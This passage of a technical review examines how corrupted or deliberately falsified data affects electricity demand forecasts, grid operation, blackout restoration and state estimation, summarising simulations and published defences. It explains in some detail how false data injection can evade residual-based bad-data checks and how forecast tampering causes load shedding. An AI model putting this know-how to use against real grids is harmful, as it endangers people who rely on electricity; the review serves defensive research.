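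The review also covers federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without handing over their own data. This suits electricity forecasting because customers are often reluctant to share their records. Each participant has less influence over the result, so one corrupted participant does less harm, but an attacker has more participants to target. In one experiment, some participants sent false updates to the central server during training.

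### When accurate records are out of date

Distribution shift can cause the same kind of persistent error even when nobody has tampered with the data. Suppose data centres using a steady 1,500 MW open on a grid with 30,000 MW of demand after a model's training period. A model that uses only the weather and the calendar will forecast 1,500 MW too little, almost 5% of the new total, until someone retrains it. A model that also uses yesterday's demand will correct most of the error within a day or so, since yesterday's readings will include the new data centres. But if the data centres suddenly disconnect, those readings will make the next forecast too high.

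Recent test results suggest that gradual change is manageable. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) used California data from 2021 to 2025, with the last year reserved for testing. The best model's average error was 2.55% with only past data and 2.13% when it also had exact temperatures and wind and solar figures for the next day. These yearly averages could hide a few days with much larger errors.

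Demand in extreme weather is harder to forecast because the model has few similar days to learn from. Suppose demand has risen by 500 MW for each degree the temperature fell, but rises by 800 MW per degree below the coldest temperature on record because heat pumps switch on their backup electric heaters. At 5 degrees below that record, a forecast based on the past rate will be 5 × (800 − 500) = 1,500 MW too low. The standard regression model that Song and Wang used can make the forecast worse because it includes the square and cube of the temperature, and such curves can bend sharply outside the range of the training data.

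*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an indirect measure of how unfamiliar demand data becomes when conditions change. To repair suspicious data, the paper's software first looks for a similar period in the same customer's past records. It found a close enough match for 94% of the suspicious cases in ordinary conditions, 73% after a change of season and 55% during rare events. These percentages don't measure the error in the resulting demand forecast, which could be large or small.

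Distribution shift also makes false data harder to recognize. In a record heatwave, correct readings may look more suspicious than false ones chosen to resemble a normal day.

### Newer forecasting models

More recent models are often more accurate than the ones in the Swiss experiment, but they are still vulnerable to bad data. One group, called state-space models, keeps a short list of numbers that summarizes the past and updates it with each new reading. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) trained one on the hourly demand of a single large customer. It forecast the next 12 hours from the past 84, with an average error of 6.53%. A single customer's demand is usually harder to forecast than a whole country's, because individual habits don't average out.

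The researchers then altered the past demand readings as harmfully as they could without setting off an alarm. In three versions of the model that they had already trained to resist attacks, average errors still rose to between 2.3 and 4.9 times their normal level. These figures can't be used to rank the three versions because the alarms allowed different amounts of tampering.

In a separate test, an attacker with no access to the model caused about as much error as weaker versions of a standard attack that used the model, and at least 33% more than the weakest version. So keeping a model secret gives limited protection, as the Swiss experiment also suggested.

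Anand and Pappas also explain why some state-space models are more fragile than others. An error that enters the model at one hour goes through the same calculation at every later hour. If each step multiplies the error by 1.05, it grows to 3.2 times its original size after 24 steps, whereas a factor of 0.95 leaves less than a third of it. A factor above 1 does more harm when the model uses a longer history or forecasts further ahead. In a small test on an artificial signal, the possible damage grew steadily with both the length of the history and the length of the forecast.

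Developers train another group of newer models, called time-series foundation models, on large collections of data from many fields. A utility can then use one as is or train it further on local data. Kaljevic and colleagues compared four foundation models with four models trained only on local data, using demand data from New England, California and an unnamed North American utility.

Three of the eight models, Chronos-2, TimesNet and Informer, could use information about the next day, such as temperature forecasts. Chronos-2 is a foundation model, while the other two train only on local data. TimesNet looks for repeating cycles, such as the daily and weekly patterns in demand. The researchers gave all three models exact information about the next day, then added random errors to it. "Moderate" errors in the table were about as large as those of a simple statistical forecast of the same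 input, and "severe" errors were five times as large. The figures are average percentage errors in the demand forecast. Those for Chronos-2 are from the version with further local training.

| Area | Model | Past data only | Exact next-day data | Moderate errors | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | Chronos-2 | 3.23 | 1.67 | 2.46 | 7.29 |
| New England | TimesNet | 4.02 | 1.91 | 2.19 | 5.17 |
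| New England | Informer | 4.36 | 2.37 | 3.19 | 9.13 |
| Unnamed utility | Chronos-2 | 2.69 | 1.99 | 2.58 | 5.62 |
| Unnamed utility | TimesNet | 3.14 | 2.24 | 2.47 | 5.33 |
| Unnamed utility | Informer | 3.64 | 2.72 | 3.23 | 5.84 |
| California | Chronos-2 | 2.55 | 2.13 | 2.60 | 3.75 |
| California | TimesNet | 3.08 | 2.40 | 2.50 | 3.72 |
| California | Informer | 3.87 | 2.96 | 3.49 | 7.42 |

Chronos-2 was the most accurate with exact data, but TimesNet did better once the errors reached the moderate level. Under severe errors, TimesNet's advantage was large in New England and almost zero in California. Kaljevic and colleagues suggest that random errors disturb repeating cycles less than they disturb individual readings, though they did not test that explanation separately.

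The table also shows that when information about the next day contained severe errors, every model in every area did worse than it had with past data alone. For Chronos-2 in New England, the forecast error was more than twice as large. An operator that suspects that its weather data is wrong may therefore get a better forecast by leaving the data out, if it has a model ready to run without it.

All these errors were random and independent. Kaljevic and colleagues acknowledge that real weather forecasts can be wrong in the same direction for hours, so the table probably understates the effect of a weather forecast error of a given size. It is even less useful for estimating the effect of deliberate attacks.

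Shi and colleagues tested attacks on two newer models, TimesFM and TimeLLM, by altering the data on past electricity use. TimesFM is a foundation model, and TimeLLM adapts a language model to forecasting. They measured the change with relative squared error, which compares the attacked forecast with the forecast from clean data. A value of 0 means the forecast didn't change, and a value of 1 means it changed as much as it would if it were replaced with a flat line at its average.

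On two of the three datasets, the attacks produced values of 0.5 to 1.3 for TimesFM and 0.8 to 10.4 for TimeLLM. Those are large changes, but the altered inputs also differed greatly from the originals, at 2.4 to 11.5 on the same scale. The results show that the attacks can cause the models to make large errors, but not that small changes to the inputs are enough. On the third dataset, some values ran into the thousands, probably because the clean series were nearly flat, which makes the measure hard to interpret.

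Net load forecasts also depend on wind and solar forecasts, which have similar weaknesses. *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting* (2026) compared six solar forecasting models in five US climate zones, using weather errors modelled on those of a real forecasting system. Models built from many decision trees were the most accurate with perfect weather data, but their accuracy fell quickly as the errors grew. Some neural networks handled medium and large errors better. *Robustness of short term wind power forecasting* tested six wind forecasting models with falsified data, and none stayed accurate under very strong attacks.

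Errors in the demand and solar forecasts can add up. If the demand forecast is 500 MW too low and the solar forecast is 400 MW too high, the operator will expect 900 MW less net load than it will have to meet. The same bad weather data could cause both errors, for instance by showing a mild, sunny day instead of a hot, cloudy one.

### Are more accurate models more fragile?

Several of these experiments seem to show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Chronos-2 and the decision-tree models were the most accurate on good data but lost their lead when the data got worse. *FUSION* (2025) found a sharper reversal on artificial data with missing values, random errors and sudden jumps. An LSTM had by far the lowest error of three models on clean data, but its squared error grew eightfold on corrupted data, making it the worst of the three.

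Other results don't fit this pattern. Informer was the least accurate model in its group on exact data, and the worst or nearly the worst on data with severe errors. In the Swiss experiment, the feed-forward network was the least accurate on clean data and the most affected by both attacks. Chen and colleagues are right that a low error on clean data doesn't make a model robust, since all three of their models failed badly. But their results give no reason to think a less accurate model would be safer.

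Anand and Pappas think the simple, nearly linear behaviour that helps state-space models forecast well also makes them easier to attack. Yet when they trained their electricity model to resist attacks, its average error on clean data fell by about 4%. They attribute the gain to less overfitting (fitting accidental details of the training data). The same training made a road-traffic model slightly less accurate. Song and Wang's method barely reduced accuracy on clean data.

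These results make more sense if we divide a model's sensitivity into two parts. One part is necessary because demand depends on temperature, and a model that ignored temperature would miss the rise in demand during a heatwave. The other is an exaggerated response to patterns that hardly ever occur in real weather, which seems to have been a large part of the Swiss result. Better training can reduce the exaggerated response without making ordinary forecasts worse, but it can't remove the necessary part. If demand rises by 240 MW for each extra degree, even a perfect model will forecast 480 MW too little when its temperature data is 2 degrees too low.

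## When does a wrong forecast lead to a shortage of power?

A demand forecast that is too low causes a shortage only if the error exceeds the reserve and the operator can't start more plants in time. Most errors are far too small to cause one. In simulations, attacks have caused shortages on many days, partly because the attacks caused very large forecast errors and partly because the simulations left out most of the ways operators correct a bad forecast.

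### From a low forecast to missing power

Take an hour in which customers will use 10,000 MW, and suppose the operator commits enough plants the day before to cover the forecast plus 3% reserve. If the forecast is too low by a fraction e, the committed plants can produce:

Committed capacity = 10,000 × (1 − e) × 1.03

Chen and colleagues' neural network had an average error of 1.58% on clean Swiss data. If actual demand is 10,000 MW, a forecast that is 1.58% too low comes to 9,842 MW. With a 3% reserve, the committed plants can produce 10,137 MW, which is enough. If the forecast is 8% too low, it comes to 9,200 MW and the plants can produce only 9,476 MW, leaving a gap of 524 MW. The reserve covers forecasts that are up to about 2.9% too low.

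Errors below the limit still do some harm, because the same reserve has to cover equipment failures. In this example, a perfect forecast leaves 300 MW to spare, and the 1.58% error cuts that to 137 MW. If a 250 MW plant then fails, the operator has 50 MW left with the perfect forecast but is 113 MW short with the error.

Some gas turbines and hydroelectric plants can start within minutes. If the operator has 600 MW of such plants standing by, supply rises from 9,476 MW to 10,076 MW and the shortage disappears. Customers notice nothing, and the only effect of the forecast error is the cost of running some expensive plants for a few hours. But the margin is only 76 MW, so almost any further failure would bring the shortage back.

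The operator also has to discover the error in time to start more plants. Suppose a new forecast made two hours ahead is only 2% too low, at 9,800 MW. With 3% reserve, the operator needs 10,094 MW but has only 9,476 MW, so it starts the fast plants. But if the new forecast uses the same false temperatures, it will be 9,200 MW again, and the operator will have no reason to start them. The operator will then get its first warning when metered demand during the day exceeds the forecast for those hours.

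A grid with enough capacity can still run short of power, because each plant has a ramp limit, the fastest rate at which it can raise its output. If demand climbs by 1,200 MW between six and seven in the morning and the running plants can add only 900 MW in an hour, the grid will be 300 MW short at seven, even if the same plants could meet the full demand by eight.

A wrong forecast can lead to a shortage of power even when the error is no larger than expected. *Enhanced Ramping Product Design to Improve Power System Reliability* (2019) simulated a grid with 54 slow-starting generators and found cases in which ordinary unit commitment led to load shedding even though the error in the net load forecast stayed within the range assumed in planning. The operator had allowed for the size of the error but had not made sure that the running plants could respond quickly enough.

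### Why low forecasts cost more than high ones

If the forecast in the example is 8% too high, the operator commits 11,124 MW, which is 824 MW more than it would with a perfect forecast. If each unneeded megawatt costs $20 an hour in fuel and start-up, the mistake costs about $16,500 an hour.

A forecast that is 8% too low leaves 524 MW of demand unmet. Planners price this shortage using the value of lost load, an estimate of what it costs customers to go without a megawatt-hour of electricity. *Stochastic Unit Commitment in Low-Inertia Grids* (2019), for example, uses it to weigh involuntary load shedding against the cost of using reserves. At an assumed $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the shortage costs $5.24 million an hour, more than 300 times as much as the high forecast. The low forecast would still cost more than ten times as much if both assumed prices were off by a factor of five in the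 direction that narrows the gap.

Fast-starting plants remove most of this difference. If they produce the missing 524 MW at $200 per megawatt-hour, the low forecast costs about $105,000 an hour. That is still more than the high forecast costs, but far less than a shortage would cost.

High forecasts can be expensive too. Chen and colleagues tampered with temperature data for a simplified Swiss grid to push the forecast up. Small changes mostly added start-up costs, while larger ones sometimes produced a completely different plan for which plants to run. On some days this added four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000, or roughly a fifth of a normal day's cost.

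In *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting*, Zhang, Wang and Hug (2021) found that forecasting too little demand cost more than forecasting too much by the same amount. They used a 30-bus test system, a standard model of a grid, with six generators and three batteries. (A bus is a point where lines, power plants or customers connect.) They generated 10,000 random forecasts within 10% of actual demand, planned each day from a forecast, and then let the simulated operator correct the plan by adjusting generators, using the batteries or shedding load.

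The effect of forecast errors also depended on the time of day. It was small between hours 7 and 12, when demand was steady and the batteries still held plenty of energy, and much larger between hours 15 and 19, when demand was rising and the operator had fewer ways to respond. The forecasts were also less accurate in the later hours, which explains part of the difference.

Zhang and colleagues then trained forecasting models to minimize operating cost instead of error. The best neural network made slightly larger errors than one trained in the usual way (5.49% on average, against 5.36%) and forecast too much demand in 54% of cases instead of 52%, but it reduced the average extra cost caused by forecast errors from 22.3% to 19.2%. So an operator can save money with a model that is less accurate by the usual measure, as long as its errors tend to be in the less expensive direction. *How to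 predict and optimise with asymmetric error metrics* (2022) found a similar pattern in an engineering competition, where forecasting too little demand markedly affected the final cost.

### Simulated attacks on whole grids

Chen and colleagues used their tampered forecasts to plan the operation of simulated grids. The simplified Swiss grid had seven generators with a total capacity of 11,900 MW, a single combined demand and no limits on transmission lines. In ten weeks of data, the researchers changed temperatures by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C) to lower the demand forecast.

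An attacker with past records caused load shedding on 27% of days, and one who could query the model did so on 31%. Ramp problems were about three times as common. The committed plants could not raise their output fast enough on 90% of days with the first attacker and 86% with the second. On one of the days with load shedding, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500 MW generator switched off, and midday demand then exceeded the forecast by more than 1,000 MW. On another day, the false forecast hid a steep rise in demand in the early morning.

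In Chen and colleagues' second paper, the grid had a network of lines and a separate forecast for each local load. The main tests used the IEEE 14-bus system with Swiss demand data from 122 days. The system's plants could produce 15,500 MW, more than one and a half times the highest demand of the year. Clean forecasts caused no load shedding.

In the strongest case, the attacker knew the layout of the network and could change temperatures by up to 5 °F (2.8 °C). The simulated operator then had to shed load on more than 100 of the 122 days. An attacker who knew the layout could cause load shedding on more than 40 days by tampering with a single local forecast. An attacker who knew nothing about the network and chose forecasts at random also caused load shedding, but had to tamper with more forecasts.

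The grid had more than enough plants to meet demand on each of those days. The false forecasts caused shortages because too few plants were running, or because the running plants could not raise their output fast enough or send power where customers needed it.

The researchers also simulated one day on the larger IEEE 118-bus system, tampering with five and then ten local forecasts. In both cases the plan switched off several generators that a plan based on clean forecasts would have kept running. Some lines exceeded their limits, some of the remaining generators reached full output, and some customers lost power. At one bus, customers were disconnected because the plan had switched off the generator there. This example shows that a few local errors can cause trouble elsewhere on a network, but not how often, since it covers only one day and an attacker who knew the network.

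The 14-bus results are counts of days with any load shedding, so a day with a very small amount counts as much as a day with a widespread shortage. The results also depend heavily on the 3% reserve. In the earlier tests, temperature changes of up to 4 °F gave the same type of neural network an average error of 11.68%. In the 10,000 MW example, a forecast 11.68% too low leaves the operator 903 MW short even after using the reserve, unless something else makes up the difference. Nothing else could in the simulation, because the operator committed plants once, a day ahead, and then had to meet actual demand with the plants already running.

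### How real operation differs from the simulations

Chen and colleagues' forecasts were realistic before the researchers tampered with them. PJM publishes the average error of its own demand forecasts every month, and it is close to the Swiss model's 1.58%. The table uses reports by PJM (2026) and a presentation by Kimmel (2026), a PJM engineer.

| Month | All hours | Peak hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
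| December 2025 | 1.78% | 1.57% | PJM |
| February 2026 | 1.76% | 1.71% | PJM |
| April 2026 | 1.44% | 1.33% | PJM |
| June 2026 | 1.63% | 2.09% | PJM |
| July 2026 | 1.60% | 1.77% | Kimmel |

Monthly averages hide the days that matter most for shortages. PJM therefore also lists days on which the forecast it made at 18:00 the day before was wrong by more than 3% at the peak hour. That threshold happens to be close to the 2.9% limit in the 10,000 MW example. PJM's report for February discusses forecasts that were too low on the 17th and 20th, and its report for December discusses one that was too high on the 17th.

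Forecast errors can also grow in extreme weather without causing a power shortage. During a winter storm in late January, PJM saw some of its highest peak demand ever and made relatively large forecast errors, according to the trade publication RTO Insider's *load forecast error* page. But PJM had overestimated demand, which is expensive but did not leave it short of power.

Real reserve rules are also more varied than a fixed 3%. In *Application-Driven Learning*, Dias Garcia, Street and colleagues (2021) explain that operators usually set reserve with simple rules based on past forecast errors, such as their standard deviation or most extreme values. If the standard deviation is 2% and the operator holds three times that, it has a 6% reserve. In the earlier example, this would reduce the shortage caused by an 8% error from 524 MW to 248 MW. Covering that error completely would take a reserve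 of 8.7%, and covering an 11.68% error would take 13.2%. An operator that sized its reserve from normal errors of 1% or 2% would have no reason to hold that much every day.

Human operators add a further margin. Dias Garcia and colleagues quote a report for 2019 in which California's grid operator, CAISO, described "routine upward biasing" of its hour-ahead and 15-minute-ahead forecasts. Its operators also started extra gas plants before the evening, when solar output falls and net load rises quickly. These steps help against a low forecast without operators having to know whether a sensor fault, an attack or an ordinary mistake caused it.

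CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) shows that the practice continued between 2023 and 2025. In the hours when net load peaked, operators adjusted the hour-ahead and 15-minute forecasts more than the five-minute one. This makes sense because some plants can still be started an hour ahead, while a high forecast five minutes ahead would mostly make running plants produce too much.

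CAISO can also commit extra plants after its day-ahead market closes. On just 4% of days in 2025, it aimed to cover all but the highest 2.5% of possible net load outcomes. Even if that much cover would be enough to absorb the effect of an attack, it may not be in place when one happens.

Some studies include a few of these corrections. Zhang and colleagues let the operator adjust generators and use batteries during the day, but they used random errors and did not report how often load shedding occurred. *Mind the Intention* (2026), which studies hidden flaws planted in forecasting models during training, lists later work on attacks that raise dispatch costs, distort solar forecasts or disrupt restoration after a blackout. A more realistic version of the 14-bus test would combine tampered forecasts with repeated updates, fast-starting plants and operators who can overrule the software.

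Until researchers run such a test, the 14-bus figures show how often false data made the day-ahead plan unworkable if nobody changed it. On a real grid, the share of days with load shedding would probably be much lower, because an attacker would have to keep the weather data false through several updates while demand readings increasingly contradicted the forecast. Load shedding would be most likely on a day when the fast plants were already in use, or when the updates relied on the same weather service as the original forecast.

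### Restoring power after a blackout

Operators have much less room for error when they reconnect customers after a blackout. Chao, Ma and Zhang simulated this in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* on a modified IEEE 123-bus feeder, a model of a local distribution network. Faults had split the network into four microgrids, small networks that each had to supply their own customers without the main grid. The operator planned to reconnect customers in up to four stages, using demand forecasts to decide how many to add at each stage.

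Demand just after an outage is hard to forecast because heaters, refrigerators and air conditioners that have been off all start at once. Engineers call this cold load pickup. For homes reconnected in the morning, the study used:

Demand = normal demand × (1 + 1.33 × exp(−t / 11.5))

At reconnection, demand is 2.33 times its normal level, and 11.5 minutes later it is still about one and a half times normal. A forecast that was accurate before the blackout could therefore be badly wrong when power returns.

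The power came from inverters, electronic devices that connect batteries or solar panels to the network. Most produced a fixed amount set in advance. Each microgrid had one grid-forming inverter, which sets the local voltage and frequency and can adjust its output to balance supply and demand. After the first stage, the model limited how much that inverter could change its output between stages, to keep the frequency from falling too far.

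Chao and colleagues tampered with the weather data used in the forecasts at seven buses, then tested each restoration plan against actual demand. The table shows where the plans failed and how much of the load in each microgrid lost power.

| Microgrid | Failed stage | Forecast demand | Actual demand | Load not restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – | – | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 3,004 kW | 3,013 kW | 21.6% |
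| 3 | 3 | 1,469 kW | 1,475 kW | 1.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 2,822 kW | 2,844 kW | 81.0% |

The demand figures come from a test with eight altered weather inputs. The last column shows the result of altering the fewest inputs that caused a failure, between four and eight. A standard attack that changed 72 inputs did slightly more damage in microgrid 4, about the same in microgrid 2 and none in microgrid 3.

In microgrid 4, the size of the forecast error mattered less than how far the grid-forming inverter could adjust. The second stage failed even though the forecast was only 22 kW too low, less than 1% of demand. In the first stage, the microgrid had coped with an error of 21 kW, over 3% of demand at the time, because the inverter could still use its full range.

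These small margins also make the result weaker evidence of the danger from attacks. All three failed stages had errors below 1%, and ordinary demand forecasts are often wrong by more than that. The study assumed that the forecasts would be accurate without an attack, so it didn't test whether ordinary errors would cause the same failures. They probably would, which would make the plans too fragile to use even if nobody tampered with the data.

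The simulated operator also had to follow the plan as written. A real crew could reconnect fewer customers in the failed stage, or wait until demand from the first group had settled. Customers would get their power back later than planned, but 81% of the load would not have to stay disconnected. Chao and colleagues suggest holding extra reserve and taking more power from the fixed-output inverters in the early stages, so that the grid-forming inverters have more spare capacity to respond.

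Small isolated networks have narrow margins because they can't import power from neighbours and, with few customers, unusual behaviour by one of them has a larger effect on total demand. An unexpected 100 kW in a 3 MW microgrid is the same share of demand as 1,000 MW on a 30,000 MW grid, where it would take the failure of a large power plant to cause such a gap. Inverters also lack the heavy spinning parts that give conventional generators inertia, so frequency falls faster unless the inverters' controls compensate almost immediately.

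### Shortage, load shedding and cascading blackout

These simulations all model shortages and load shedding, which differ from the cascading failures behind the largest blackouts. For example, a city that uses 1,000 MW might have a local power plant that can produce 400 MW and two transmission lines that can each carry 600 MW. On a normal day, the plant produces all 400 MW and each line carries 300 MW. If one line fails, the other can carry the full 600 MW.

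Suppose the forecast for the city is too low and the operator leaves the local plant off. Each line carries 500 MW and every customer has power, but the grid is no longer protected against the failure of a line.

If demand then rises to 1,300 MW, the lines can deliver at most 1,200 MW, so the city will be 100 MW short even if power plants elsewhere have plenty to spare. This is one way a single wrong local forecast can cause load shedding on a grid with enough total capacity, as in the 14-bus tests.

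Operators can respond to such a problem with controlled load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers. With demand at 1,000 MW, the operator could disconnect 400 MW of customers before a line fails, so that either line could carry the remaining 600 MW alone. PJM ordered American Electric Power to shed load in this way during the 2022 windstorm. Operators can often limit the harm by keeping hospitals connected and rotating the outages among neighbourhoods.

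Some researchers treat controlled load shedding, which automatically disconnects some customers when frequency falls, as a normal part of planning. *A Corrective Frequency-Constrained Unit Commitment with Data-driven Estimation of Optimal UFLS* (2025) looks at island grids, where keeping enough generators running to survive every failure can be expensive. Its method weighs that expense against the cost of shedding. As the assumed cost of shedding rises, the plan relies less on disconnecting customers and more on generators that provide inertia and respond quickly.

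In a cascade, each failure causes the next. If one of the city's two lines fails before the operator has disconnected anyone, the other has to carry 1,000 MW. Its relays then disconnect it to prevent damage, and the whole city loses power. The sudden loss of 1,000 MW of demand also disturbs the rest of the grid. On a more complicated network, the power that the two lines carried could shift to other lines and overload them too.

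Neither Chen and colleagues nor Chao and colleagues simulated this kind of sequence. Their models search for a workable way to run the grid in each hour or stage and count the customers who can't be served. They leave out the relays that disconnect overloaded lines one after another, so the results don't measure how often a false forecast would start a cascade.

A demand forecast that is too low could make a shortage more likely by using up reserve and leaving lines heavily loaded when something else fails. But a shortage caused by a forecast error usually develops over minutes or hours, which gives operators time to start other plants or shed load. They may lose that time if false measurements make the grid look healthy.

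## Can false measurements mislead operators about the state of the grid?

False measurements can mislead operators when the false readings are consistent with one another. Control centres look for bad data by comparing related readings, which exposes many broken meters. In 2009, researchers showed that an attacker who changes enough related readings together can shift the calculated state of the grid without setting off the usual alarm. Machine-learning detectors catch some of these changes, but detectors that score almost perfectly in simple tests often score much lower in stricter ones.

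### How state estimation finds a bad reading

State estimation works out the voltages and power flows across the whole grid from imperfect readings, including in places that have no meter. Its basic equation is:

z = h(x) + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, e is the list of meter errors, and x is the unknown state, which consists of the size and angle of the voltage at every bus. The angle describes how far the alternating voltage at one bus runs ahead of another's, and power generally flows from the bus that is ahead to the one that is behind. The function h models the network, using the lines in service and their electrical properties to calculate what each meter should read in a given state.

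The software searches for the state whose predicted readings come closest to the actual ones, giving accurate meters more weight. The difference between a reading and its prediction is the residual, and large residuals suggest bad data.

For example, three equally accurate meters might measure the flow on a line carrying 100 MW. The best estimate of the flow is the average of their readings. To test the fit, the software squares the difference between each reading and that average, divides it by the square of the meters' typical error (1 MW here), and adds the results to get J. With three readings and one unknown, J exceeds 6 about 5% of the time when the readings are uncorrupted, so 6 is a reasonable alarm level.

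| Case | Readings (MW) | Estimate (MW) | Residuals (MW) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All meters honest | 100, 101, 99 | 100 | 0, 1, −1 | 2 |
| One reads 30 too high | 130, 101, 99 | 110 | 20, −9, −11 | 602 |
| Two read 30 too high | 130, 131, 99 | 120 | 10, 11, −21 | 662 |
| All read 30 too high | 130, 131, 129 | 130 | 0, 1, −1 | 2 |

One bad meter easily sets off the alarm. The software can then remove the 130 MW reading, which has the largest residual, and average the other two to get the correct 100 MW. With two bad meters the alarm still goes off, but the accurate meter now has the largest residual. If the software removes that meter's reading, the other two agree almost perfectly and the estimate becomes 130.5 MW. When all three meters read 30 MW too high, the residuals are the same as when all three are accurate, so there is no alarm.

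Commercial software uses the same kind of test on much larger sets of readings. Oracle's software manual page *Bad Data Detection* gives an example with 500 more readings than unknowns, where the alarm level is about 553, so a J of 480 passes and one of 610 fails. When the test fails, the software looks for the bad reading by comparing residuals, after adjusting each for how much it normally varies.

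The test also depends on the network model. If the model shows a line as connected when its switch is open, accurate readings won't match the predictions, and the software may raise a false alarm or throw out good data. State estimation has failed in real events for reasons like this, with no attacker involved.

### False readings that pass the test

*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that the three-meter problem exists on whole networks. The paper used a simplified linear model, the DC model, in which z = Hx + e. H is a table with a row for each meter and a column for each unknown, and each entry is the effect of that unknown on that meter's reading. In the three-meter example, H is a single column of three ones.

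Suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimated state by c. If the attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residuals are:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The right-hand side is the original set of residuals. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is. With three meters and c = 30, the attack adds 30 to every reading, as in the last row of the table.

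On a real network, the readings don't all have to change by the same amount. Suppose line A brings 300 MW into a substation, customers there use 100 MW and line B carries the other 200 MW onwards. Raising only the reading for line A by 30 MW leaves 30 MW unaccounted for. If the reading for the customers also rises by 30 MW, the substation balances again and the reading for line B need not change. The reading at the far end of line A would also have to match, so the false pattern extends to neighbouring equipment.

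In simulations on the IEEE 300-bus system, Liu, Ning and Reiter found that changing 10 of the 1,122 meters was usually enough to put a chosen error into the estimate of one part of the grid's state.

Such an error could hide an overload. In the earlier example of a city with two transmission lines, each line could carry up to 600 MW. If one carried 650 MW while the control centre's estimate showed 500 MW, operators would have no reason to reduce the flow. The line's relays measure current locally, so they could still disconnect it, but operators would have had no chance to prepare for the loss.

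### What an attacker would need, and how operators can respond

The proof assumes that the attacker knows H and can change the right readings before state estimation uses them. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) called these strong requirements in the journal version of their paper. A grid's layout changes often because of maintenance and equipment failures, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in protected substations.

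Utilities can make access harder by protecting selected meters and their communications. If the protected meters are enough to determine the whole state, any false state will contradict at least one of them. This could be expensive, because the 300-bus system has about 300 unknown angles in the DC model, and the utility would have to protect at least that many well-placed meters, or about 27% of the total. The software would also have to give the protected meters priority over the others, or it might remove a correct reading, as it did in the two-bad-meter case.

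Independent sensors help in a similar way. Phasor measurement units measure voltage angles directly and use satellite signals to time their readings, which gives state estimation more data to compare. But an extra sensor only helps against this attack if the attacker can't change its data too. Operators can also deliberately change the network's configuration so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the engineering body IEEE, lists this "moving target" approach among the available defences.

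Some engineers first responded to the 2009 result by pointing out that real grids aren't linear. Control centres often use the more accurate AC model, and readings that fit the DC model perfectly may not fit the AC one. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, tested such attacks on the IEEE 14-bus system. The AC test caught attacks designed with the DC model unless the attacker knew at least about half of the network's layout. An attacker who knew the whole AC model shifted one voltage angle by 4 degrees without changing J, which averaged 43.6 with and without the attack. If a line carries 500 MW when the angles at its ends differ by 10 degrees, for example, a false shift of 4 degrees at one end changes the estimated flow by about 200 MW.

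The AC model therefore makes an attack harder but does not prevent it. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, argue that any test based on residuals can miss such an attack, because it only measures how well the readings fit a physically possible state.

Operators also have information that the test doesn't use. They can call a power plant, compare readings with those of a neighbouring grid, or notice that demand in one town has jumped for no apparent reason. Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledged in 2011 that experienced staff might recognize an attack this way. Nobody knows how reliably they would, especially during a storm, when many readings are unusual.

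### Machine learning as a detector

A machine-learning detector can use some of this extra information by learning what normal data looks like. If a line usually carries 100 MW at 3 am, the detector may flag three readings near 130 MW even though they agree with each other. Developers usually train a detector on examples of normal and false data, then measure how well it tells the two apart in new examples.

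Many papers report the result as an F1 score, which combines recall (the share of attacks that the detector catches) with precision (the share of its alarms that are correct):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. One that catches 90 of 100 attacks and raises 10 false alarms scores 0.9.

A detector's high score often applies only to the type of attack used in its training. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) describes five detectors trained on attacks of the a = Hc type on the 14-bus system. Four of them scored at least 0.989 on new examples of the same attack. Those four scored 0, and the fifth scored 0.092, on false readings produced by a neural network that had learned from past measurements.

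The standard residual test also missed these readings, because it only checks for readings that disagree too much, and these agreed too well. The neural network had learned the regular patterns in the data but left out most of the random meter error. In the three-meter example, readings of 130.00, 130.01 and 129.99 give a J of 0.0002. Genuine readings with a typical error of 1 MW would agree that closely about once in 10,000 sets. On the 14-bus system, J was usually about 41 for genuine data and about 8 for the machine-generated data, while the standard alarm only went off above 56.9. This suggests a simple improvement, which is to also raise an alarm when J is unusually low.

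A test can also raise an alarm when J is unusually low, without using machine learning. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) found that such a test caught up to 99% of three types of machine-generated attack. The standard test caught at most 5%, with about as many false alarms. The new test would not catch the original attack from 2009, because that attack adds to real readings and leaves J unchanged. Liu, Wu and Liu did not test attackers who adapt to the new alarm.

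Their other paper shows how much a detector can depend on the layout of the grid. A neural network trained on raw measurements scored 0.75 against machine-generated attacks, but 0 after the researchers switched lines in or out without retraining it. A detector that used only J scored 0.995 before the change and 0.994 after it. Grid operators switch lines routinely, so a detector that needs retraining each time would be of little use.

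*Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) also uses the structure of the network, specifically the loops formed by its lines. The paper reports that its method outperformed several machine-learning detectors on IEEE test systems.

Attackers can also choose false data to fool a machine-learning detector. Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, did this in simulations of four IEEE systems with 14 to 300 buses. An ordinary neural network caught only 30% to 40% of these adversarial examples. Adding such examples to the training data raised this to 59% to 64%. With their own defence, which adds randomly generated values to each set of readings before the detector processes it, the detector caught 92% to 96%.

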